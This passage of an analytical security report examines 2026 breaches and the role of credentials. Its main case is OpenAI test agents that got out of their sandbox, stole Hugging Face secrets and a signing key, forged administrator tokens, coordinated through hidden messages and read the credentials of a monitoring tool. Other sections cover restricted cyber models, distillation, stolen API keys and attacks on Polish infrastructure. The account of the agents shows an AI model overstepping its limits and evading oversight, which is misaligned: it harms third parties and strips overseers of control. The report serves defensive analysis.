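| 12–13 | The internal network and four code repositories | Credentials |

The rented server belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says the program on it did not require authentication, but the programmer Simon Willison, summarizing a talk by OpenAI, says it had a weak key.

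Fixing the flaw that let the agents out of the test environment would probably have delayed them only briefly. OpenAI had blocked an earlier flaw on July 5 and 6, and agents got out through another within a day of the tests resuming.

Cancelling the 14 user credentials might have delayed the agents for longer because, unlike a human attacker, they seem to have been unable to register accounts. But other OpenAI agents had found six exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work, so more were probably available.

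Everything the agents did inside Hugging Face depended on the two flaws in its dataset processing, which gave them access to a worker and the credentials stored there. The company would have had to fix both flaws, because the first alone was enough to expose production credentials. It presumably did not know about either.

A company can restrict permissions without knowing which flaw an attacker will find. A server that processes strangers' datasets has no obvious need for keys to the company's source code or its VPN. If the workers' accounts had been unable to read those secrets, the agents would have needed another way to take each of the last four steps in the table. They might have found one, because they also gained complete control of at least one server, where other programs may have kept credentials. But finding it would have taken more flaws, more time or both.

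According to noze, the chain "broke on identities, not on code". This is a fair description of the second half of the attack, but the agents had to get onto a worker before they could use the overpowered shared account. Like the ARTEX campaigns, both halves are evidence against the premise that AI supplies skill more readily than access, because the agents used their skill to get access.

### Where narrow permissions held

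One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, took over a worker and got the temporary credentials of the server the worker ran on. The agent could use them to read information about that server and worker. Least privilege worked as intended, and the system blocked the agent's attempts to list the rest of the cluster or read the stored secrets.

According to noze, other agents got more from the same kind of credential by using server credentials to request new tokens for other accounts. So a credential that cannot read any secrets may still be powerful if agents can use it to obtain one that can. A company that checks only what each account can read will miss this risk.

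OpenAI's package server, which supplied software to the test environments, had a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could post to their main message board with the minimal permissions needed to install software. They wrote messages as folder names. Those permissions, which the task required, were enough for hundreds of agents to coordinate.

An attacker who tries everything also finds mistakes in permissions more easily. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, 44 percent of them from July 11. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reports that "most actions went nowhere" but that enough of them worked to connect several independent systems.

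Suppose one credential in 100 carries far more rights than it should. An intruder who tests ten credentials has about a 10 percent chance of finding such a mistake, and testing 136, the number in that single secret, raises the chance to about 75 percent. To bring the risk back to 10 percent, the company would have to reduce its mistakes to about one credential in 1,300. Storing fewer credentials together would also help and is probably easier.

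### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen password

The secrets the agents took from Hugging Face included a signing key, which a system uses to make tokens that other systems will accept. When a user logs in, the system writes a short text stating who she is, what she may do and when the token expires. It then uses the signing key to compute a signature from that text. Other services check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. They accept any token whose signature matches its text, usually without contacting the system that issued it.

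Changing one character of a token's text invalidates its signature, so an attacker who steals an ordinary user's token cannot turn it into an administrator's. But an attacker who has the signing key can create a valid token with any name, permissions and expiry date.

| What the thief has | Accounts at risk | Does a second factor help? | What stops the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | One | Usually | Changing the password |
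| Token | One | No | Cancelling the token, or its expiry |
| Signing key | Any that the key covers | No | Replacing the key |

An attacker who steals a signing key can make a new token whenever the last one expires, so short-lived tokens, a common design for agents' credentials, don't protect against this. The theft is also hard to notice because the attacker never logs in and so doesn't appear in the login records. Replacing the key stops the attacker, but it also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key. Users may have to log in again, and each service needs the new public key.

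The access a signing key gives depends on which services accept it. On July 12 the agents used Hugging Face's signing key to forge a token for the company's internal storage service, and downloaded a private 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account. They did not need the user's password, so a stronger one would not have protected the file.

### The key left behind at OpenAI

On July 13, agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's package server, stole its signing key and made an administrator token, which the server accepted. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key material in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with a program for forging tokens. The later agents made a new administrator token and took control of the server again.

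The later agents ran on a different internal model and needed much less skill than the agents that had stolen the key, because they didn't have to find the flaw or write the forging program. The earlier agents had in effect reduced a difficult attack to a file, which helped the later ones much as leftover traces had helped one of the models that Sperisen and colleagues tested.

The agents did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server either, because they could return with a new token at any time. Deleting their administrator accounts would not have kept them out while the old key still worked.

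Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents then went beyond the package server and gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. That afternoon they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the first alert of the day. They later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

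Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm this part because their review covered events only through July 13. They also relied on the two companies for some of the technical details of the attack on Hugging Face, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze most of the records. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their account changes our understanding of who used the credentials and why, but it does not independently verify what each credential opened.

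### What revocation achieved

OpenAI had already tried revoking credentials once. On July 5 it found that agents had taken over the package server by turning a shared, low-level credential into an administrator's. It cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, stopped giving new tests the shared credential and blocked the flaw the agents had used. They tried and failed to regain administrator access on July 9, then succeeded on July 13 using a different flaw. The clean-up had kept them out of that role for about a week.

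Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. Wijk and colleagues found that agents noticed their credentials no longer worked. One told the others that a token was invalid, and others decided to wait for service to return. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped running at about 01:30 the day before, for reasons the reviewers could not establish.

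A discovery in September provides better evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a set of public web links in which the agents had stored data, including Hugging Face keys. The links had been online for more than two months, and Hugging Face had not known about this particular set. But it had revoked the keys in July, so by September they no longer worked, unlike the old keys that Truffle Security found on GitHub.

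Hugging Face first had to work out which credentials the agents had taken. The agents had encoded much of what they sent, so a simple search of the company's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Cancelling only those would have left the other three-quarters working. The company found the rest in the logs with the help of an open AI model, after commercial models refused to analyze the attack. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

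The revoked credentials also helped to identify the attacker. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20, while investigating the takeover of its package server, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also contained the same account on the outside service and the address of OpenAI's package server, and the companies realized they were probably looking at one incident.

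### Layers that share a key

OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It also says that least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

Keeping the failures of several controls independent is difficult. If three controls each fail in 10 percent of attempts, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 1 of 1,000 attempts. But if one stolen secret can switch off all three, and attackers get that secret in 10 percent of attempts, all three fail together in at least 100 of 1,000.

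To reach Hugging Face's source code, a user needed a key to the repositories and a connection from the internal network. The agents found the repository key at 19:32 on July 11 and the VPN key at 20:18, both among stored secrets that they could read from the workers. Anyone who could read those secrets could therefore get past both protections. OpenAI had the same weakness on July 19, when agents that had taken over its servers could also read credentials for the tool meant to detect them.

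OpenAI says its agents succeeded against "hardened production environments", which overstates how secure Hugging Face was and makes the models look more capable. Hugging Face lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among its weaknesses, and says a capable human could have found the same flaws. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what such agents could do to a company with narrow permissions throughout. The refusals that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent met suggest that such a company would be harder to attack, although 700 agents could keep trying after many refusals.

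Detection failed at both companies even though the tools worked. Several of Hugging Face's systems produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using the package server to exchange messages and get into the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop.

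## Restricted AI models: when the expertise itself is behind a login

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. An AI company can similarly cut off criminals who depend on its hosted model by closing their accounts, though it can't take away the knowledge of attackers who taught themselves to break into networks. When a developer reserves its best cyber models for approved users, attackers who lack skill need a credential to get it from those models.

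Anthropic and OpenAI both took this approach in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that it gives the two companies a say in which defenders get the best tools, in a field where the advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure.

### Who can get an account

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could strengthen their own systems first. In June it added 150 organizations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

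Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Anthropic loosens them for approved users. How much the model will do therefore depends on the account's authorization, not on access to a separate, secret model.

OpenAI's trusted-access program, Daybreak, works similarly. Approved users get fewer refusals from its ordinary models, and some organizations also get models built for cyber work.

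| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | Work it covers | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Identity check |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks, building attack tools | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users, review with the US government |
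| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attacks, research on flaws | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they do red-team work, for example with professional certifications or an edited report of a past test. Approved users may work only on their own organization's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for customers. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

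Individuals who apply to OpenAI for access must be at least 18 and pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 1 they have also needed a physical security key, which holds a passkey that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI says organizations can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others.

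These checks are much better at establishing a person's identity than his intentions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties, rewards for reporting flaws, from two companies he had broken into and extorted. Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters, so a criminal with a real passport and a record of bounties might well qualify. But he would have given up his anonymity, and would have the same reason as an employee to fear being caught.

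OpenAI says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on other safeguards as well. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' access and asked them to verify again, which suggests it had approved people without a proper check.

The companies exclude some legitimate defenders too. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organization, including a risk that someone could force it to hand over its access and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Governments can also take access away. In June 2026, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable, including to defenders who had come to rely on it. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore it to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial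 release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

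One member of the group was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and so already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, adds that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story came out.

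Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

This looks more like an insider case than a break-in. The group apparently needed no software flaw and little technical skill. It used a contractor's login, and the contractor's permissions seem to have covered a model he had no reason to use. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. If so, it had not noticed the problem from its own records of who was using the model.

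David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A leak does become likely when that many people have access. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 percent with 2,000 people and about 10 percent with 100. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that people on a random forum had.

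A leak of this kind does less damage than theft of the model itself. The outsiders could query Mythos Preview until someone closed the account, but they had no copy of the model.

### Twenty-four thousand false customers

Most people use AI models without showing identification. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell access.

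The copying method is called distillation. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. The three developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax had collected over 13 million of those.

The copying campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic recognized the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, matching timing and very similar requests. It could ban the accounts it found, but the resellers replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

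The problem grew after Anthropic published these figures. Between May and July 2026, it counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, another Chinese developer, more than nine times the total for the three earlier campaigns. Banning one group of nearly 5,000 accounts did not keep Alibaba out, because it quickly moved its requests to a second group.

All of this happened on models open to the public, where opening an account takes little more than an email address and a way to pay. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A passport check makes each false account harder to open, and 24,000 of them would be very hard to get, but someone who wants to plan an attack needs only one. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose software got past automated identity checks at online marketplaces and financial exchanges. He also tricked people into completing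 real identity checks and then took over their verified sessions.

Attackers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to keep the skill after losing the account. Anthropic's experiments found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous cyber abilities even if few of those answers concern cybersecurity, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these developers and favors export controls against China, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But if it is right, guarding only the answers about cybersecurity will not limit cyber skill to people with accounts.

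### Stolen keys to AI services

An attacker who steals a customer's API key doesn't need to open a false account. Anthropic says he can sell the key or run his attacks at the owner's expense, and that the provider's records will point to the owner.

The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organizations ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other victims, including a French retail chain. In both cases, the requests appeared to the provider to come from a paying customer.

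*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool, sold on a restricted forum, that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Bitsight, a security company, found the tool while studying 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Buyers supply the keys, and the seller runs no model. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 computers. It expects thieves to start selling AI keys solely for use in such tools.

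Pogorelec writes that this arrangement gets around the provider's safety training. It is hard to see how a stolen key alone could do that, because the requests still go to the same model with the same safeguards. But a stolen key does make refusals less risky for the attacker. If he keeps asking forbidden questions, the account he risks losing is somebody else's, and he may have more keys.

Companies that hold many customers' AI keys are obvious targets. OpenCode, which makes a programming agent, runs an optional service called Console where teams can store keys to AI providers. The Hacker News reported in *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) that an intruder reached an old OpenCode system on October 16, 2026, and may have exposed the keys of 1.4 percent of Console's users. Deleting a key from Console did not disable it, because the AI provider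 that issued the key would accept it until the owner cancelled it there. Console's spending limits would not stop a thief who used the key directly with the provider.

One user reported $449 of charges on two accounts for work he had not run, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used the keys. It said the breach was related to a large distillation attack but did not explain how. Copying a model this way takes an enormous number of requests, so it would make sense for the people doing it to want other people's keys.

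In early November, three more companies that serve developers, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed breaches. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, described them as part of a wave of attacks in which hackers either steal AI credentials to run models at others' expense or use AI tools to attack faster. The WorkOS breach seems to be the second kind, since a researcher's escaped agent caused it.

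Customers usually have to pay for what a thief does with their AI key, whereas US bank customers are spared most losses from stolen passwords. An AI provider is better placed than its customer to notice that a key is suddenly being used to scan strangers' networks, but it earns money from those requests unless it gives a refund. For its cyber program, OpenAI also requires customers, except some government bodies, to cover outsiders' claims if anyone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This gives customers a good reason to guard their keys but doesn't help them detect a theft.

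### Keys that unlock more than the public gets

The thefts reported so far have mostly involved ordinary keys, which give a thief the ordinary model. A key belonging to an approved cyber customer would be worth more because it could give the thief skills that OpenAI denies to the public. OpenAI reduces refusals for particular projects within an organization, and software gets this access with a key from one of those projects.

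GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved internet addresses should stop a thief who tries the key from his own computer, but it would not stop one already inside the customer's network.

Anthropic is getting rid of long-lived keys instead. Keys for Defense Access already expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, that tier will not accept keys at all. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement, in which programs must use short-lived credentials that Anthropic issues at the time of each request. A stolen seven-day key works for another half a week on average, compared with the month that the activist had. But as with the list of addresses, an attacker who stays inside the customer's systems may be able to keep getting new credentials.

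Attackers have tried to reach restricted models. The Russian-speaking criminal who beat identity checks also stole an AI company's keys, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days. He wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but failed.

### What the delay is worth

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. This is the best evidence that restriction works, although Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Restriction kept the most capable models from attackers, but they still did a great deal of harm with models that anyone could use, breaking into dozens of organizations.

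The advantage is also temporary. Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. With the same lag, a model as good as Mythos Preview would become available without a login around November 2026. The wait may be longer for cyber skills, since Kimi K3 was still well behind in the British and American tests in July.

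In the invented example, attackers have usable credentials for 200 organizations. Suppose open models let them handle 120 break-ins a year, while a restricted model would let them handle 1,000. Keeping attackers away from the restricted model spares 80 organizations, but only until open models can also handle 1,000. The delay has a lasting benefit only if defenders use it. If they cancel half the credentials in that time, attackers hit 100 organizations instead of 200.

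Skilled criminals seem to be moving to open models already. Bitsight found that mentions of these models on criminal forums had risen sharply, and that forum members rank them by how readily they comply. Some criminals remove a model's safety training themselves. When they run a model on a rented server, no model provider checks their requests, keeps records or bans them. Investigators also lose a source of evidence. Anthropic, for example, could describe the activist's campaign only because he had used its model.

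Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Its staff first tried to analyze the intruder's actions with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company.

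Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

Both cyber programs now cover incident response, so an approved company should meet fewer refusals, though Anthropic warns approved users to still expect some. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but the agents at Hugging Face had administrator rights in under 13 hours, so a company that applies after discovering an intruder is probably too late.

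## Polish energy sites, December 2025: what a login to physical equipment permits

In the cases described so far, attackers copied data, deleted it or ran AI services at someone else's expense. On December 29, 2025, attackers used their access to damage equipment at wind farms, solar farms and heating plants in Poland, during snowstorms and freezing weather. They wanted to destroy things and never asked for money. They had administrator rights at dozens of sites, but customers kept their heat and electricity.

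An attacker who wants to cause physical harm may need to know how to get in, how to operate the equipment and, for lasting damage, how to defeat the safety systems and the staff who can take over by hand. A stolen or guessed password can replace much of the knowledge needed to get in, but the attacker would still need to learn how equipment such as a turbine works.

### Thirty substations with default passwords

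The main account of the attack is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer attacks.

The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms at the substations that connect them to the grid. These substations usually have no staff, so technicians and the grid operator work on them remotely. Each one had a FortiGate firewall whose remote login was open to the internet and did not require MFA. A few weeks later, an unskilled attacker broke into hundreds of firewalls of the same make.

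Nobody knows exactly how they got past the firewalls, because the attackers erased the records. Some of the firewalls had contained serious flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several of them. Requiring a second login factor would have blocked that route, but not necessarily an attack that exploited a software flaw.

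Behind the firewalls, the attackers mostly needed only default passwords, which a manufacturer or installer sets and the owner is supposed to change.

| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote controllers | Let the grid operator monitor and control the substation | Made them unable to run |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | Shut them down so that they could not restart |
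| Control-room computers, at some sites | Display the state of the substation | Destroyed data |
| Communication converters | Connect older devices to the network | Reset them and locked out their owners |

Some of the damage was permanent, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*.

At some substations, the administrator password on the control-room computer was not the default. The attackers tried to break it and failed, and those computers survived. As with the Akhter brothers, the same people tried the same thing, and their success depended on whether they had a working credential.

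### Why the heat and power stayed on

Wind and solar farms can generate electricity without a connection to the grid operator. When the remote controllers failed, the operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing power.

CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. They may not have known how, or they may have preferred to break the controls, after which they could not use them for anything else. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 percent of Poland's output. CERT Polska's analysis suggests the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once.

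The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They entered through accounts without a second factor, stole the database of the organization's user accounts and gained administrator rights, after which passwords no longer limited what they could do. They started a destructive program on more than 100 computers, but security software detected it changing decoy files and stopped it. A modified version failed the same day.

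The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they went from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach remote equipment. A controller (a small industrial computer that runs machines such as pumps and valves) at the heating plant was on the same network and still had its default password. The controller gave them a way into the rest of the plant.

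The attackers studied the plant for about a week. On December 29 they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set new passwords to lock out the staff. The staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and the outage was short.

The staff did all this without knowing they had been attacked. Maintenance was under way, and they blamed a contractor's mistake, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Good backups helped them recover even though they had mistaken the cause.

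Polish politicians disagreed about how much danger the attacks posed. A senior minister said they came "very close" to a "blackout" for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. The minister's figure matches the large heating plant's customer count, so he or she may have meant a loss of heat there rather than a failure of the national grid. Without its computers, that plant would have been harder to run but might still have produced heat.

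The attackers were experienced. The Record reports that the attacks on the farms and the large plant were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service. Dragos, an American industrial security company, had previously named a different group with moderate confidence, which has attacked electrical systems since 2015.

AI seems to have added little. On the same day, the attackers attacked a manufacturing company with a program that CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote. The program overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

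### The Mexican water utility

AI did far more of the work in a series of break-ins in Mexico. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI against 11 government organizations and a water utility between December 2025 and February 2026.

The utility serves the Monterrey area. In January 2026, the attacker got into its office network and told Claude to explore it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server linking this network to the systems that monitor and control the water equipment. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and the attacker had shown no real knowledge of them, but Claude worked out what the server was for and picked it as a valuable target.

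The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of default passwords and passwords tailored to this victim, and tried them in bulk without success. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the systems that control the water.

A password therefore seems to have stopped an attacker who had plenty of AI help. But he had not set out to attack a water system, and may have moved on. A stronger model, such as either of the two that solved AISI's Zero Energy network, might have found another way in.

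Dragos concluded that AI gave the attacker no new industrial capability but made the control systems easier for him to notice. The company, which sells monitoring, also argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and recommends better monitoring. Prevention worked in Monterrey, though Dragos may be right in general.

### What AI can do once it is inside

AI's ability to get into networks is well established. The evidence that it can also operate industrial equipment is newer and comes mostly from tests.

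In October 2026 the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced complete plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered leading models did so in only 18 to 32 percent, so strength in other areas does not guarantee success at this task. The best foreign model available for download did so in 36 percent. Frenos did not name the models, and a plan that looks complete may still fail on real equipment.

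The consultancy Booz Allen went further and tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, while the attackers at the smaller Polish plant had spent a week on reconnaissance.

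In a British test in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial site. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence about whether it could run the industrial ones. The newer version from May completed the attack.

In August 2026, five US government agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs that can read and change the memory and instructions of Siemens controllers. The targets include the three series stopped in the attack on the Polish plant. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes the attackers' search for controllers that are exposed to the internet and have default passwords or very weak login checks. The agencies wrote that AI greatly reduces the expertise needed to build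 such programs, and judged that the attackers were still exploring and preparing.

There is much less evidence that AI can help someone cause lasting damage. A safety system may shut down a turbine that runs too fast or too hot, so it does not hinder an attacker who only wants to stop the turbine. An attacker who wants to wreck it has to know which limits protect it, whether software or a mechanical part enforces them, and how quickly the staff will react. These details differ from plant to plant. Moving equipment in a laboratory does not show that a model could learn them and act on them before somebody intervened.

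### Many sites at once

An attacker who could do something simple to hundreds of plants might not need to know any of them well. Dragos says that wind and solar sites are numerous, have tight budgets, and are often too small to fall under the stricter security rules. Many also have the same configuration, so an attack that works at one site can work at the next. In Poland, the attackers had already automated part of the destruction. CERT Polska found in its surveys that the network setting that let them cross from a wind farm to a heating plant was common in Poland, and believes it is common abroad too.

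Manual control may not last long enough to deal with an attack on that scale. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The Polish plant had to recover only a few systems, and its staff were already there. Someone has to drive out to unstaffed substations, and a repair company that looks after 300 of them will not have a crew for each.

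An invented example shows how much shared passwords matter. Suppose a grid has 100 wind farms and can cope with suddenly losing up to 50 of them, and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting any given password.

| Passwords | Average number of farms lost | Chance of losing more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each farm | 30 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One for all the farms | 30 | 30 in 100 |

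Sharing the password doesn't change the average, but it makes a nearly impossible outcome a serious risk. The example assumes that the attacker's chances at each farm are independent when the passwords differ. They wouldn't be if all the farms had the same flawed firewall, so separate passwords are only part of the solution.

The Polish attack is good evidence that access to many sites does not easily lead to catastrophe. Experienced attackers chose a freezing day, had administrator rights at dozens of sites and found default passwords almost everywhere. They briefly stopped one turbine and one water treatment system. They failed to reach some of the motor controls at the smaller plant, probably because they had not studied it well enough. Dragos thinks such attackers would need deeper knowledge of particular sites, or similar access to many more of them, to disrupt operations.

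The attack was a weak test of the physical safeguards, because there is no sign that anyone tried to make the turbine destroy itself. Some safeguards are also programmable. The Siemens controllers that attackers were targeting in August include models built for safety functions, so an attacker who can change the instructions on ordinary controllers may be able to do the same on the safety models.

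Knowledge of a plant may be less of a barrier than it seems, because much of it is in documents that an attacker can open with a stolen password. The attackers in the Polish case used stolen credentials to search cloud accounts for emails and files about industrial control systems and plans to modernize them. An AI model could read thousands of such files and pick out the ones that describe a particular plant's weak points, but it could not learn what the operators know and have never written down.

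On present evidence, a login to industrial equipment is enough to break control devices and cause short outages, but not to cause a catastrophe at a well-run plant. A simple attack on many sites is the more immediate danger, because it needs only access and basic operating knowledge, and AI increasingly helps with both. Giving each device its own password would make such an attack harder, and wouldn't require predicting how good AI models will get. If an attacker gets in anyway, a plant is safer if its last safeguard is mechanical, or at least on a system that no remote login can reach.

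## The 2026 breach figures: software flaws overtake stolen passwords

Nobody knows whether the attackers in Poland got past the firewalls with a stolen password or through a software flaw. Among breaches where investigators do know, software flaws are now the most common way in. They accounted for 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 20 percent a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 percent to 13 percent. This is the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials have not ranked first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

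The 2026 breach figures are the strongest evidence against the idea that credentials limit the harm an attacker can do. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in an exposed server doesn't need a password, so a company could cancel every leaked password and still lose its data.

### What Verizon counted

Verizon gets its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigation firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized person definitely obtained data. The figures on entry routes cover about 20,000 breaches and exclude accidents and insider misuse.

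Verizon classifies each breach by the first step it can identify. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a server and uses the passwords stored there to reach everything else, as the agents did at Hugging Face, Verizon counts the breach under flaws. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, more than any other entry method it compared. Attackers exploited flaws at some stage in 32 percent of breaches, and as the first step in 31 percent. So attackers who exploit flaws mostly do so to get in, while two-thirds of the breaches that involved credential abuse began with something else.

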